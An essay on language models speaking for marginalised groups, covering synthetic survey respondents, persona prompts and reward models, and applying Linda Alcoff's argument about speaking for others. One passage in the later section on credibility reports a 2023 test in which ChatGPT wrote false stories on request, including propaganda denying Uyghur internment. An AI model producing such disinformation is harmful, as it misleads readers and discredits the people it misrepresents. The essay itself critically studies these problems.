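# Language Models Speaking for Marginalised Groups: Alcoff's Argument, the Evidence of Distortion, and How It Can Be Audited and Corrected

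## What it means for a language model to represent a group

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Market researchers, public officials, political campaigns and software developers now use them to work out what the members of a group think, want or need, which used to require finding people and asking them. The group is often small, hard to reach or badly served.

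Speaking for others means representing their needs, aims, situation or identity in their place, with or without their permission. People have long done this, and the practice has its critics. The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff's 1991 argument about speaking for others concerned human speakers, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to machines.

### How developers make a language model

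Developers begin with a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the people behind that text "data subjects" and notes that many of them do not know their text is being used and never consented to it.

The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Training goes through the collection and adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual penalty for a poor prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

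Suppose the collection held ten sentences beginning "Blind passengers need", seven continuing with "help" and three with "information". The total penalty is smallest when the model gives "help" a probability of 0.7 and "information" 0.3. So at best the model learns how often the writers of those sentences used each word, and those writers may or may not be blind. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that web text rarely comes with a record of its author's identity. Training mixes what blind people wrote with what others wrote about them.

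A model with only this training can continue text, but it answers questions unreliably. Developers therefore train it further on judgements of its answers. Annotators, usually paid workers, rank several answers to the same request. Developers commonly use these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new answers. They then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. Sometimes another language model ranks the answers instead. Ziems and colleagues observe that the annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide the finished product, although project managers and clients often choose which values the annotators should apply.

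A user's request does not change the model's parameters. Telling the model that it is a blind pensioner changes the text it continues from but supplies no facts about blind pensioners. Those facts have to come from the text the model was first trained on, from later training, or from documents that the user or the chatbot's operator provides.

### Four kinds of representation

A model represents a group most literally when it answers as a member of that group. The user writes a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with a stated identity, and then asks a question. A model that answers a survey or interview in place of a human participant is called a synthetic respondent. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and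 asked each one 15 attitude questions.

Companies already sell synthetic respondents. Suchecki and Florès explain that buyers hope to get answers in minutes, pay far less than fieldwork costs, and hear from populations that interviewers struggle to reach. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) lists piloting a questionnaire among the typical uses. Political campaigns are another market. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) describes simulated focus groups whose members differ in age, ethnicity, sexuality and religion. Wang and colleagues criticise the practice but acknowledge one reason for it, that a study may expose human participants to distressing material.

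Wang and colleagues also sort the questions for which a researcher might want to put an identity in the prompt. Some can only be answered by a member of the group, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Anyone can answer others, such as questions about immigration policy, though identity is relevant to what they say. Identity may also affect judgements such as whether a message is offensive. Finally, a company testing a product may want a wider range of reactions. A wrong answer does different harm in each case. If a model is a poor substitute for a product tester, the company may miss a design flaw. If a model answers as a woman describing womanhood, it produces a first-person account of an experience that no one had.

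The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tried "digital twins", synthetic respondents that each stand in for a particular real person. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins were especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Black adults.

A model can also describe a group from outside, listing its needs or arguing its case. Officials are often the ones who use these descriptions. American federal agencies must publish proposed rules and invite comments before finalising them. According to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), at least seven agencies report using AI tools to support their analysis of the comments, and agencies are also starting to use language models to anticipate public responses. To test how well models do this, Spangher and colleagues gave them proposed rules, asked what should change, and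 compared the output with real comments from people and organisations.

Public bodies in the United Kingdom have begun to use generative AI to write Equality Impact Assessments, according to the Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis*. The Institute sells training in consultation, so it has an interest in the warnings it gives. An Equality Impact Assessment sets out how a decision will affect people with legally protected characteristics, such as disability. The legal duty behind these assessments comes from section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality in what they do. Some proposals go further and have a model take part in a group's discussion on behalf of people who are absent. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) examines these proposals and doubts them.

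Developers of language models want to predict people's preferences and opinions. If they train a model on the pooled rankings of all annotators, it learns to favour what the larger faction prefers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of annotators who split 60 to 40 between blunt answers and answers with careful caveats. A model that learns from the average will be blunt with everybody. One remedy is to model the smaller group separately. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this by country, using reward models that score answers from the point of view of a single country's users. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates how opinion is spread across a whole population by combining predictions from personas, which represent several perspectives within each demographic group.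 Systems like these represent a group with numbers, which can still determine which answers a user gets, though a reader may never see any text in the group's name.

A chatbot may attribute a user's troubles to their identity when the user has only mentioned that identity. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who discloses their sexual orientation while writing about distress at work, without connecting the two. If the chatbot replies with sympathy for the strain of living with prejudice, it makes that connection itself. Goel and colleagues tested for this by adding one sentence, "I'm" plus an identity, to the start of real posts about distress and leaving the rest unchanged.

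This kind of attribution is hard to condemn outright, because discrimination does harm people's mental health and a counsellor who ignored it would be a bad one. Goel and colleagues object only that a pattern across a population does not establish why a particular person is unhappy. The stakes are high because therapy and companionship are among the top uses of generative AI in 2026, according to the ranking they cite.

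### Which groups count as marginalised

A marginalised group has less social power than others and less say in how it is described. Its size does not determine whether it is marginalised. Women make up about half of most populations and can still be marginalised, while a small, wealthy profession is not. In work on preferences, "minority" often just means the people whom the pooled data outvote, such as those who like answers with caveats, and being outvoted in this way does not make them marginalised. Smith reports that Pew's digital twins were error-prone for Republicans too. That is a serious fault in an opinion poll, but Republicans can correct false descriptions of themselves through parties, broadcasters and elected officials.

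Blind people meet both parts of the definition. Wang and colleagues describe past studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind participants, even though people who simulate a disability do not deal with the world as disabled people do. Using a persona prompt to make a model answer as a blind person resembles this practice. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one of them mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

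### An invented case: the bus service

In a hypothetical case, a town council is planning a new bus service and must decide on the vehicles and stops within ten days. The officer in charge has no survey of the town's blind residents and no money for one, so she asks a chatbot what they need from the service. It replies with a fluent list: spoken stop announcements, tactile paving at the kerb, braille and large-print timetables, and driver training. She puts the list in her report to the councillors under the heading "Needs of blind residents", although no blind resident has seen it.

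The officer asked for a statement of needs, but her council could easily encounter all four kinds of representation. She might tell the chatbot to answer as a blind woman of seventy and then interview it. The company that makes the chatbot might use a reward model to predict which of two replies blind users would prefer. A resident might tell the council's automated help desk that he is blind and that the 8.15 is always late, and get back a paragraph about accessible travel instead of a reply about the delays.

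Real consultations are often poor, so it would be unfair to compare the officer's shortcut with an ideal one. Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, cite evidence that older people, better-off people and car owners are overrepresented in transport planning. They write that when Boston's transit agency redesigned its bus network, elected officials spoke first at the online hearings, and residents then had a few minutes each, which most spent defending their own route.

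To simulate a meeting, Cho and Wu created 64 personas with attributes such as income, age, disability and usual means of travel, drew eight at a time, and had a language model produce each one's criticism of a route plan and a vote between 0 and 1. By changing who attended, they could measure how much attendance affects the plan, an experiment no real town could run. They state that they aimed for a controlled comparison, not realistic behaviour. The council officer, by contrast, wants to use her chatbot to learn about the blind people who live in her town.

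### Accuracy, variety and authority

Her list can fail in three separate ways. It is inaccurate if it does not match what the group's members say. Checking this requires a reference sample, which is a set of real members' answers to compare with the model's output. Suppose the council later interviews forty blind residents, and most of them say that the new stop by the clinic is across a busy road with no signalled crossing. The list doesn't mention that road, and web text about blind passengers is unlikely to mention it either. Even if every item on the list were sound advice for bus services in general, the list would have missed what mattered most in this town.

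Under a heading about the needs of blind residents, the officer's report presents a view as theirs, which is inaccurate if they do not hold it. This is true even though people can be wrong about their own needs, and an engineer may know more than a passenger about the right height for a kerb. A model may also name an obstacle that troubles nobody. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), a study of models instructed to answer as people with impaired sight, concludes that simulated users can suggest where obstacles may lie, but that confirming them takes testing with people who really have impaired sight. Researchers on algorithmic harm count misstating what a group thinks as an injury in itself, and *Necessary for What?* (2026) notes that a synthetic survey does this when it gets a comparison between groups wrong.

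A representation captures a group's variety if it shows how members disagree. Many blind people have some sight and may care more about large, high-contrast route numbers than about braille, which plenty of blind people do not read. A resident with a guide dog wants floor space near the door. One resident asks for an extra stop outside the clinic, while another, who finds her way by counting stops, wants as few as possible. A list of the most common requests could be accurate item by item without showing the councillors that these last two residents want opposite things. This is a practical defect for planning decisions, and *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) advises planners to use models to try out policies and survey questions, but not to replace resident surveys or community interviews as evidence of what subgroups prefer.

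Authority concerns whether anyone has entitled the speaker to represent the group. Blind residents might grant it by electing a delegate, asking a local association to negotiate for them, or giving permission less formally. The officer cannot grant it on their behalf by typing a question. Authority is independent of the other two standards. A delegate whom the residents chose may misjudge what they want and gloss over their disagreements, but she remains their delegate until they replace her. A sighted researcher with an excellent survey may get everything right without having any mandate to represent them.

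Whether the researcher needs one depends on what the council does with her findings. If the council treats them as a report of what forty people said, they only need to be correct. If it treats them as the residents' agreement to the plan, being correct is not enough, because only the residents could give that agreement. English law makes a related distinction. The Consultation Institute explains that, under the tests courts apply to public consultations, decision-makers must conscientiously consider what the people they consulted said, and the officer's council has not yet consulted any blind people.

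## Alcoff's argument about speaking for others

*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) starts from three true stories. In one, Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote semi-fictional first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women, taking on a Native identity. At an international feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to step aside on the grounds that her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

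In 1989 Manuel Noriega, the military ruler of Panama, annulled his country's elections. President George H. W. Bush declared in a public speech that the people of Panama had spoken, and that they wanted democracy and wanted Noriega out. Bush then planned an invasion of the country.

The last story took place at Alcoff's university. A prestigious theorist had accepted an invitation to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism, a movement in philosophy and the arts that distrusts claims to universal truth. The audience, which included many white women and people from oppressed races and nationalities, was eager to hear him. He told them that as a white man he could not speak for the feminist and post-colonial perspectives from which the criticism of postmodernism had come, and he lectured on architecture instead.

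Alcoff approves of Cameron's decision, provided the Native writers were right about the harm, and criticises both Bush and the theorist. So she needs a way to tell good cases from bad that isn't simply a rule to always speak up or always keep quiet.

### Why the obvious rules fail

Two beliefs lie behind the unease about speaking for others. One is that a speaker's position in society, such as their race, class, sex or nationality, affects what their words mean and how people receive them. Alcoff calls this position social location, and nobody can speak independently of their own. Universities set up departments of women's studies and African American studies because of this belief, holding that oppressed people should do most of the research on their own groups and most of the advocacy for them.

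The other belief is that some locations are dangerous to speak from. When privileged people speak on behalf of less privileged people, Alcoff writes, the result in many cases has been "increasing or reinforcing the oppression of the group spoken for" (quoted in *Privilege and Speaking for Others*, a 2014 handout from an MIT course). Good intentions, which nobody questioned in Cameron's case, do not prevent this.

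Alcoff uses "privilege" to mean a favourable, mobile and dominant position in a society's structures of power and knowledge, which gives a speaker the benefit of the doubt. A person can be privileged in one relationship but not in another. A teacher who knows more than her class has authority based on merit, which differs from privilege, though in practice the two are often mixed.

The rule that people should speak only for groups they belong to doesn't settle where a group begins and ends. It leaves open, for example, whether a white woman may speak for all women because she is a woman. Alcoff herself is half white Anglo-American and half Panamanian *mestiza* (of mixed European and indigenous descent). She belongs to several groups that conflict with one another, and her membership of each can be disputed.

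Under a stricter rule, people would speak only for themselves, so a privileged person would say nothing about oppression that her privilege may oblige her to oppose. A looser rule would permit only some people to speak for others, but someone would have to decide which people. Alcoff would like to undermine the American government's habit of speaking for the "free world", but not Rigoberta Menchú, a Quiché activist who speaks for the Indians of Guatemala ("Indian" is Menchú's own word).

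Alcoff deliberately extends her argument to people who describe others without claiming to speak for them. Suppose a charity worker tells a donor that a village has no clean water. She is describing the village, and she is also asking for a well in its name. It may be impossible to speak for people without conveying information about them, and a description given in their absence can easily stand in for what they would have said. *Privilege and Speaking for Others* asks students whether there is really no difference between the two. Surely there is some, since a table of birth rates describes people without requesting anything on their behalf. Alcoff suggests in a note that if no description is free of values, then all speech advocates for someone or something, but she does not defend that premise. Her argument requires only the weaker claim that in many cases nobody can cleanly separate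 describing people from speaking for them.

In both practices a speaker represents other people. Alcoff argues that the speaker interprets them from her own social position, rather than discovering their true selves and reporting what she found. The audience receives a public version of the person, which Alcoff calls "more unified than any subjective experience can support". This is so even when people speak for themselves, since they too present certain traits and leave out others. Others make decisions after hearing the public version, and those decisions can affect the people it represents, including those who never heard what was said about them.

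Permission helps less than one might expect. Alcoff once asked her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room, and a student once authorised Alcoff to speak for her at a meeting with the chancellor. Elected politicians have a more formal authorisation of the same kind. Yet unless a representative simply reads out a text that the other person wrote, she still has to interpret what that person wants. And the people for whom others speak seldom have the power to grant permission, or to control the representative afterwards. (Wendy Salkin, a guest on Philosophy Talk's *Who Speaks For You?* (2024), has since written a book on the ethics of such informal representation.)

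### The two premises

Alcoff takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault the idea of a ritual of speaking. The term covers more than the words. It takes in the speaker, the listeners, the people whom the words affect and the social setting in which all this happens. She then sets out two premises that critics of speaking for others usually leave unstated:

1. The ritual of speaking always bears on the meaning and truth of the words, so a speaker's location and context are never irrelevant to the content.
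2. Some contexts and locations are on the side of oppression and others on the side of resistance to it. They are therefore politically unequal and, because politics has a connection with truth, unequal as sources of knowledge too.

The claim about meaning is fairly easy to accept. *Privilege and Speaking for Others* lists everyday cases, such as the remark that a candidate has excellent handwriting, which is ruinous in an academic reference. Alcoff's own examples concern who gets listened to. In many situations, listeners presume against a woman but take a man seriously. When writers from oppressed races and nationalities insisted that all writing is political, influential readers ignored the idea or dismissed it as silly or resentful, yet it was treated as an original truth when prestigious European philosophers said it.

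Alcoff's claim that a speaker's location affects truth is harder to defend. An opponent can agree that location affects which claims people believe but deny that it affects which claims are true, and Alcoff concedes that her examples don't refute this. She replies that the opponent assumes a particular conception of truth, on which a statement is true if it matches a reality free of all human interpretation. Since Kant, and more plainly since Hegel, many philosophers have thought that truth of this kind would be out of reach by definition. Alcoff leans towards a coherentist account, in which truth emerges from how the elements of a situation fit together, and the speaker's location is one of those elements.

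*Privilege and Speaking for Others* offers a more modest reconstruction. What an utterance says depends on its context, including who is speaking, and whether it is true depends on what it says, so its truth depends on its context. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish enough to support Alcoff's second premise. It shows that the same words can make different claims when different people say them, but not that a claim with a fixed meaning could be true when an opposition leader in Panama makes it and false when an American president does. For example, it is true that Noriega annulled the elections, whoever reports it. Readers who reject Alcoff's theory of truth can still accept most of her practical advice, because speakers who want to avoid doing harm have to consider the effects of their words anyway.

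The first premise implies that a case of speaking for others can't be judged only by whether the speaker did enough research, which Alcoff considers necessary but not sufficient. An outsider could study Native women's lives for years, get every detail right, and still publish first-person novels that leave less room for Native authors.

The premises also imply that speakers don't fully control what their words mean, since the meaning depends partly on the listeners' situation. Speakers can try to take that situation into account, but they never know all of it, and Alcoff remarked that written and electronic communication was making it steadily harder to know anything about it. She still holds speakers responsible for their words. Although she is uneasy about using "I" and "we", she keeps both in her prose because impersonal constructions would hide who was responsible.

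Alcoff argues that a speaker's location bears on the meaning and truth of a claim but does not determine them. This is her answer to what she calls the charge of reductionism, the complaint critics may make that her argument reduces assessing a claim to checking the claimant's identity. She met a version of this charge in person. After she strongly defended "The Race for Theory", an essay by the literary critic Barbara Christian, a friend who thought less of it wondered whether a wish to value African American writing against all odds had shaped her judgement. Alcoff also denies that location is a fixed essence. People occupy several locations and can move, more easily in some cases than in others, and no location gives a person absolute authority to speak.

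That answers the charge as a general objection, but it doesn't settle how much weight location should carry in a given case. Alcoff says only that the influence varies. The friend's question was therefore fair, and it is still fair to ask about any particular verdict.

### The case against retreat

Alcoff calls the refusal to speak for anyone but oneself "retreat." Someone who retreats says that she knows only her own narrow experience and makes no claims beyond it. Alcoff thinks this is sometimes the right response, depending on who retreats, because privileged people often ought to talk less and listen more. But people who retreat do not always listen more. Some may settle into a comfortable life and feel justified in it because they have persuaded themselves that they had no alternative.

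Alcoff's main objection to retreat is that it makes political action much less effective, and her chief example is Menchú. Landowners and the government exploited the Indians of Guatemala so severely that people commonly died of malnutrition and insecticide poisoning on the plantations where they had to work. Menchú's parents became activists, and the army tortured and murdered them and her brother. She decided to learn Spanish and travel abroad to tell people about the massacres. In her autobiography she says her story is the story of all poor Guatemalans. She was speaking for the Quiché and for 33 other Indian communities with their own languages, customs and beliefs. Alcoff says that by speaking out, Menchú publicised the situation, raised money for the revolution and put pressure on the Guatemalan and American governments.

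Menchú had seen what could go wrong when outsiders spoke for her people. Landowners and the government had often paid interpreters to mistranslate the Quiché. A group of progressive Europeans had misjudged what her village needed and brought new agricultural products, and her family stayed friendly with them while patiently resisting their ideas. She went to work as a maid in the city to learn Spanish, so that the Quiché would no longer depend on others to describe their situation. The movement also tried to train every activist in every task, which made it less vulnerable if someone died or turned traitor. Alcoff concludes that people can reduce the dangers of speaking for others without giving up the practice.

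The story of the interpreters also helps explain Alcoff's claim that representations construct people. An interpreter can mistranslate only if there is something to get right. Similarly, every account of the Quiché involves interpretation, but some are still false.

When Menchú spoke for the Quiché, at least, she was speaking for her own people. A defender of retreat could therefore applaud her and still ask European visitors to stay quiet. Her example refutes a ban on anyone speaking for others, but it is weaker against a ban that applies only to outsiders, so Alcoff has to rely on other arguments against that narrower ban.

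Alcoff develops these arguments against the philosopher Joyce Trebilcot, whose 1988 essay proposed a partial retreat from speaking for others. Trebilcot accepted that a total ban would cripple political work, so she limited her retreat to her own lesbian feminist community. There she gave up speaking for other women and trying to get them to adopt her beliefs in place of their own. She feared that persuading a woman, or speaking for her, would interrupt that woman's own effort to make sense of things, and she regarded this as coercion and even a kind of violence. She did not urge other women to follow her example; doing so would have broken her own rule.

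Alcoff agrees that speaking for others is sometimes a form of violence, but she denies that anyone, even in a small and friendly community, can speak in a way that affects only herself. She imagines a support group for women who have survived sexual abuse, whose members agree that each will speak only her own truth. The agreement has merit, because people respond to trauma and recover from it in different ways. Then one woman describes incest between brothers and sisters as sexual play. Another is struggling to hold on to her judgement that her brother assaulted her, and is tempted to think it was all harmless fun. The first woman makes that judgement harder to hold on to, even if she keeps saying that she is giving only her own view.

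Saying "I speak only for myself" therefore doesn't cancel the effects of one's words, and only helps the speaker avoid responsibility for them. Silence also has effects, since it leaves the prevailing descriptions of people unchallenged. Alcoff suspects that some people avoid speaking for others because they want to be safe from criticism, since someone who makes no claims about others can't get them wrong. She thinks this is a bad reason, because mistakes are unavoidable in politics and theory and often contribute something.

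Trebilcot could accept the whole story of the support group and still keep most of her position. Talking about oneself may influence a listener, but it probably interferes with her less than telling her what her own experience meant. If so, Trebilcot's rule would reduce the harm without removing it, and Alcoff's proposals are also meant only to reduce it.

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak's 1988 essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?" gives the response closest to Alcoff's own (a subaltern is a person at the bottom of a social order, with little or no access to power). Spivak criticised Foucault and his fellow philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who had rejected speaking for the oppressed. She thought they took for granted that oppressed people know their true interests and can simply state them. In her view, they also hid their remaining authority behind modesty, because by withdrawing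 they promoted a particular picture of oppressed people's experience. But she thought speaking for others was dangerous too. She preferred "speaking to", in which the intellectual keeps talking, does not assume that the other person's reply will be pure or authentic, and leaves room for a reply that might tell the history differently.

Alcoff wants people to speak with and to others wherever they can, and she says that places such as classrooms, hospitals, workplaces, welfare agencies and aid organisations would have to change to allow it. She accepts Spivak's warning that what oppressed people say will not necessarily be liberating or reflect their true interests. But she thinks the act of speaking has value in itself, because those who speak are no longer merely the objects of somebody else's knowledge. When no such conversation is possible, speaking for others may be the best option.

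### Four questions for a speaker

Alcoff offers four questions for those occasions. She warns against treating them as an algorithm, and says activists and theorists were asking them before she wrote them down.

Alcoff argues that speakers should ask why they want to speak. Some people have learned from their sex, class, race or academic titles to assume they are probably right, while others have learned to speak hesitantly and apologetically. Someone whose first impulse is to teach a less privileged person rather than listen should resist that impulse long enough to examine it. Alcoff adds that choosing not to speak is also a use of privilege, since only people who have the opportunity to speak can give it up.

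An African feminist scholar, writing from inside a university, found this self-examination too comfortable. One published version of Alcoff's essay contrasts colonial administrators, who speak for others without qualms, with activists and academics, who have begun to feel uneasy about it. The critic replied that the academy works like a colonial administration, with its own district officers, court clerks and "natives", and differs mainly in that its members are sometimes embarrassed by the hierarchy. She also complained that feminists swing between total involvement in other people's affairs and complete withdrawal, when they need a balance that both sides have agreed on. The complaint about extremes is unfair to Alcoff, who rejects both. The demand for agreement is harder to answer, because Alcoff's questions are ones speakers ask themselves, and a speaker can examine her motives carefully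 without giving the people she speaks for any say in the outcome.

A speaker should also ask how her location and context affect what she is saying, and include the answer explicitly in what she says. Alcoff recommends doing this with other people, who may notice what the speaker can't. She objects to the common practice of just opening with a disclaimer about oneself. For example, a white middle-class man might state his race and class, apologise for any limitations, and then give the talk he would have given anyway. Listeners who don't share his location still have to translate his terms into theirs, judge whether his analysis fits their circumstances and work out what difference his background made. The disclaimer may even raise his standing, as his peers give him credit for candour and he feels freer to go on. It would be better to explain how his background affects his argument. A man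 lecturing on housing might say that he has never rented, that he probably underrates the fear of eviction, and that his argument for short leases depends on how common that fear is.

The speaker must also be accountable for what she says, which in practice means staying open to criticism and making a real effort to understand it. If she feels a quick urge to dismiss an objection, she should be cautious. Alcoff accepts that people may disagree about whom a speaker should be accountable to, and she treats this as a political choice.

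The last question is the most important one in the essay. Anyone judging a case of speaking for others has to examine the "probable or actual effects of the words", a phrase that *Privilege and Speaking for Others* preserves in English. This means considering where the words go and how they affect who gets to speak, who is believed, and people's material lives. The speaker's credentials and the content of the speech are not enough to decide the case.

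Alcoff then returns to the opening stories. The Panamanian opposition had accused Noriega of corruption and of standing in the way of democracy, in nearly the same words as Bush. She argues that when an American president made the accusation, it strengthened the belief that corruption is the main cause of Latin America's poverty and that the United States is on the side of democracy there, and it obscured the United States' part in torturing and killing people who tried to set up democratic governments. The theorist's retreat deprived the audience of any contribution from him on an important subject and of the chance to discuss it. If Cameron's books did disempower Native women, they worked against her stated aims, and she was right to step aside.

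Such verdicts apply only to a particular speaker, audience and setting, and someone has to make the assessment again if any of these changes. A suspect source also doesn't permanently discredit an idea. Alcoff borrows Spivak's remark that an upper-class European man's invention of the telephone doesn't prevent people from using it in an anti-imperialist revolution. A speaker's location matters to the extent that it alters the effect of their words, and the test of that effect is whether it will help to empower oppressed people.

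### Who decides whether the effect is good

Alcoff insists only that effects must count, and admits in a note that she has left open how to evaluate a particular effect. This is a large gap, because two people can agree on everything that followed from a speech and disagree about whether it did any good. Someone who thought Noriega's removal mattered more than the reputation of the United States might approve of Bush's speech by the same test. Alcoff (2011) later made a related complaint about critical social theorists in general. She wrote that they can describe who makes which claims to knowledge and criticise all of those claims, but have mostly given up saying what knowledge ought to be.

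The effects themselves are also uncertain. Alcoff offers no evidence that Bush's words changed what anyone thought about Latin America. Her reading is plausible, but it is a causal claim that needs testing.

Cameron's case raises the question of whose report to trust. The writers in Montreal complained that her books disempowered Native *authors*, but Alcoff, in applying her test, asks whether they disempower Native *women*. The two groups overlap, but their interests may differ. A Native novelist competes with Cameron for publishers and readers, while a Native woman who doesn't write might welcome the books, resent them or never hear of them. The writers were well placed to speak about the harm to themselves, but their complaint didn't establish what other Native women wanted.

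*Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, a later essay by the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, is about this problem. A freelance journalist named Helen told him that she had abandoned a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black, and offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. Neither of them had the relevant experience, yet under the rules they both knew, she was supposed to defer to him.

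Táíwò accepts the theory behind those rules, standpoint epistemology, which holds that knowledge depends on social position, that marginalised people have advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and that research should reflect this. He rejects the habit of applying it by deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present, because getting into an influential room usually takes some earlier advantage. His own parents entered the United States under a 1965 law that favoured skilled workers, and their position helps to explain his advanced classes at school and his place at university. He compares the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans who hold advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. The facts that made him unlike the people in Helen's story also led to his receiving offers on their behalf.

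Deference can therefore contribute to what Táíwò calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. He grants that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room, and that deferring is often better than what went before. But he argues that it also lets people avoid a responsibility that is partly theirs by handing it to someone else, which is close to Alcoff's complaint about retreat. Jacobin's introduction to an interview with him, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), adds that deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships among people who share a cause.

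This makes Alcoff's advice harder to follow but doesn't refute her argument, since she says herself that privilege varies from one relationship to another and that a speaker's social location never gives them absolute authority. A speaker who steps back and listens also has to ask how she came to hear from these people rather than others.

An observer can apply the effects test in some cases without a full account of what the group wants. She can find out whether Native authors publish more or less after an outsider's success, or whether the Quiché still need hired interpreters, and she has to assume only that both groups would like to be heard.

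Other effects cannot be judged without hearing from the people affected. Even if the Europeans who visited Menchú's village had predicted the results of their farm products perfectly, they would have needed the villagers to tell them whether those results were an improvement. But once the villagers can tell them, there is much less need for anyone to speak in the villagers' place. The test is therefore hardest to apply where the case for speaking for others is strongest, among people whom no one can reach or who cannot safely speak.

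The difficulty is smaller when a need is plain and people have already voiced it. Táíwò describes the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where, within a month of a change in supply, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Working with outside scientists who had laboratories, residents handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and showed that the agency's figures were false. Anyone who spoke for Flint after that could judge the effect of their words by whether the lead was removed from the water.

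Few needs are as undisputed as that one. Usually some members of a group want something that others oppose, and speaking for the group gives power to one side. Asking the members will reveal the disagreement but won't resolve it, and if Spivak is right, their answers may not reveal their true interests. Menchú spoke for 34 communities that differed in language, custom and belief. Alcoff judges her by what her words did to help stop the massacres, which nearly all of those communities could be expected to want. If Menchú had been recommending how to divide the land afterwards, the effects might have been good for the Quiché but bad for their neighbours, and Alcoff's test would have given no way to decide which effects to count.

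## Whether the argument applies to a language model

Alcoff wrote about human speakers, who have a position in society, stand to gain or lose by speaking, and can ask themselves why they want to speak. None of this is obviously true of a language model. But much of her argument concerns what happens when an audience learns about a group from someone outside it, and that can happen even if no person wrote the words.

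### Whose social location

Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a model has no inherited wealth, skin colour, citizenship or childhood, and loses nothing when taxes rise or jobs disappear. If social location means a place in society defined by such things, a model doesn't have one.

The people behind a language model's output do have social locations, from the writers of its training text to the annotators and the company offering the chatbot. The council officer's list of blind residents' needs depended on all of these people, and on the officer herself, who attributed it to the residents. Alcoff's ritual of speaking includes more than the words and the speaker, so her premise that location affects meaning fits this case quite well. The premise is harder to apply to a chatbot, though, because listeners can usually find out something about a human speaker's background,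 while a chatbot's user can't find out who wrote the sentences behind a particular answer or what the annotators believed about blind people.

Neuman draws a more hopeful conclusion from the model's lack of a biography. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Rawls sought impartiality by removing identity. Neuman suggests that a model might reach it by combining the accounts of a vast number of identities while having none of its own, which he calls a "view from everywhere". If he is right, Alcoff's worry about privileged speakers is much weaker for a model. Human advocates have read only a small fraction of what marginalised people have written, and those who benefit from a policy may slant their accounts of it.

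Neuman offers this as a hypothesis and gives three less flattering explanations of why a model's answers might sound impartial. The model might be averaging the opinions in its training text. It might be reproducing the norms of educated, English-speaking institutions, because affluent and well-connected people write and preserve more documents. Marginalised groups may appear in the training text through outsiders' descriptions. Or annotators might have rewarded the model for using words such as "fairness" and "inclusion".

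He proposes experiments to tell these apart. A researcher could invent three groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, give each a population, an income and a level of health, and ask a model to choose a policy for them. She would then give the groups familiar names, such as Christian and Muslim, and keep their circumstances the same. If the choice changed, the model would be responding to the names. She could also make a historically dominant group the worst off, to see whether the model still favoured the group that usually attracts sympathy. Neuman reports no results from these experiments.

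Even a perfect score would show only that a model treats groups impartially. It could be impartial between the Orins and the Taves and still misdescribe what both of them want. People also don't usually look for impartiality in someone who speaks for them. Menchú was not impartial between plantation workers and landowners, and she would have been little use to the workers if she had been. Neuman himself holds that a government can't fulfil a duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, a practice he calls "technocratic ventriloquism".

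### Whether people give chatbots the benefit of the doubt

Privilege, in Alcoff's sense, includes a presumption in the speaker's favour. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, argue that generative AI can be given the same presumption. They start from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which listeners believe someone less than they should because of prejudice against her identity. When a machine is involved, they argue, the injustice also requires a "credibility excess", meaning that people believe the machine's account over that of the group it discredits. They think this is likely because AI output seems objective and reaches a very large audience.

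Kay and colleagues' argument is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They cite research in which AI-written propaganda persuaded people about as well as articles by professional propagandists. That research measured how convincing the text was, not whether people presumed in favour of its source. They also cite a January 2023 test in which ChatGPT complied with 80 of 100 requests for false stories, including one for propaganda denying the internment of Uyghurs in China. The test recorded what an old model would write and did not measure whether anyone believed it. A direct experiment would show people conflicting statements about a group's needs, label one as a chatbot's and the other as a group member's, and then swap the labels. Kay and colleagues report no such experiment, so it is still unknown how large the presumption is and who grants it.

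How much people trust a language model's answer probably varies with the audience, as Alcoff says privilege does. An official with a ten-day deadline and no survey has more reason to trust a fluent answer than a blind resident who reads it.

### Motives and effects

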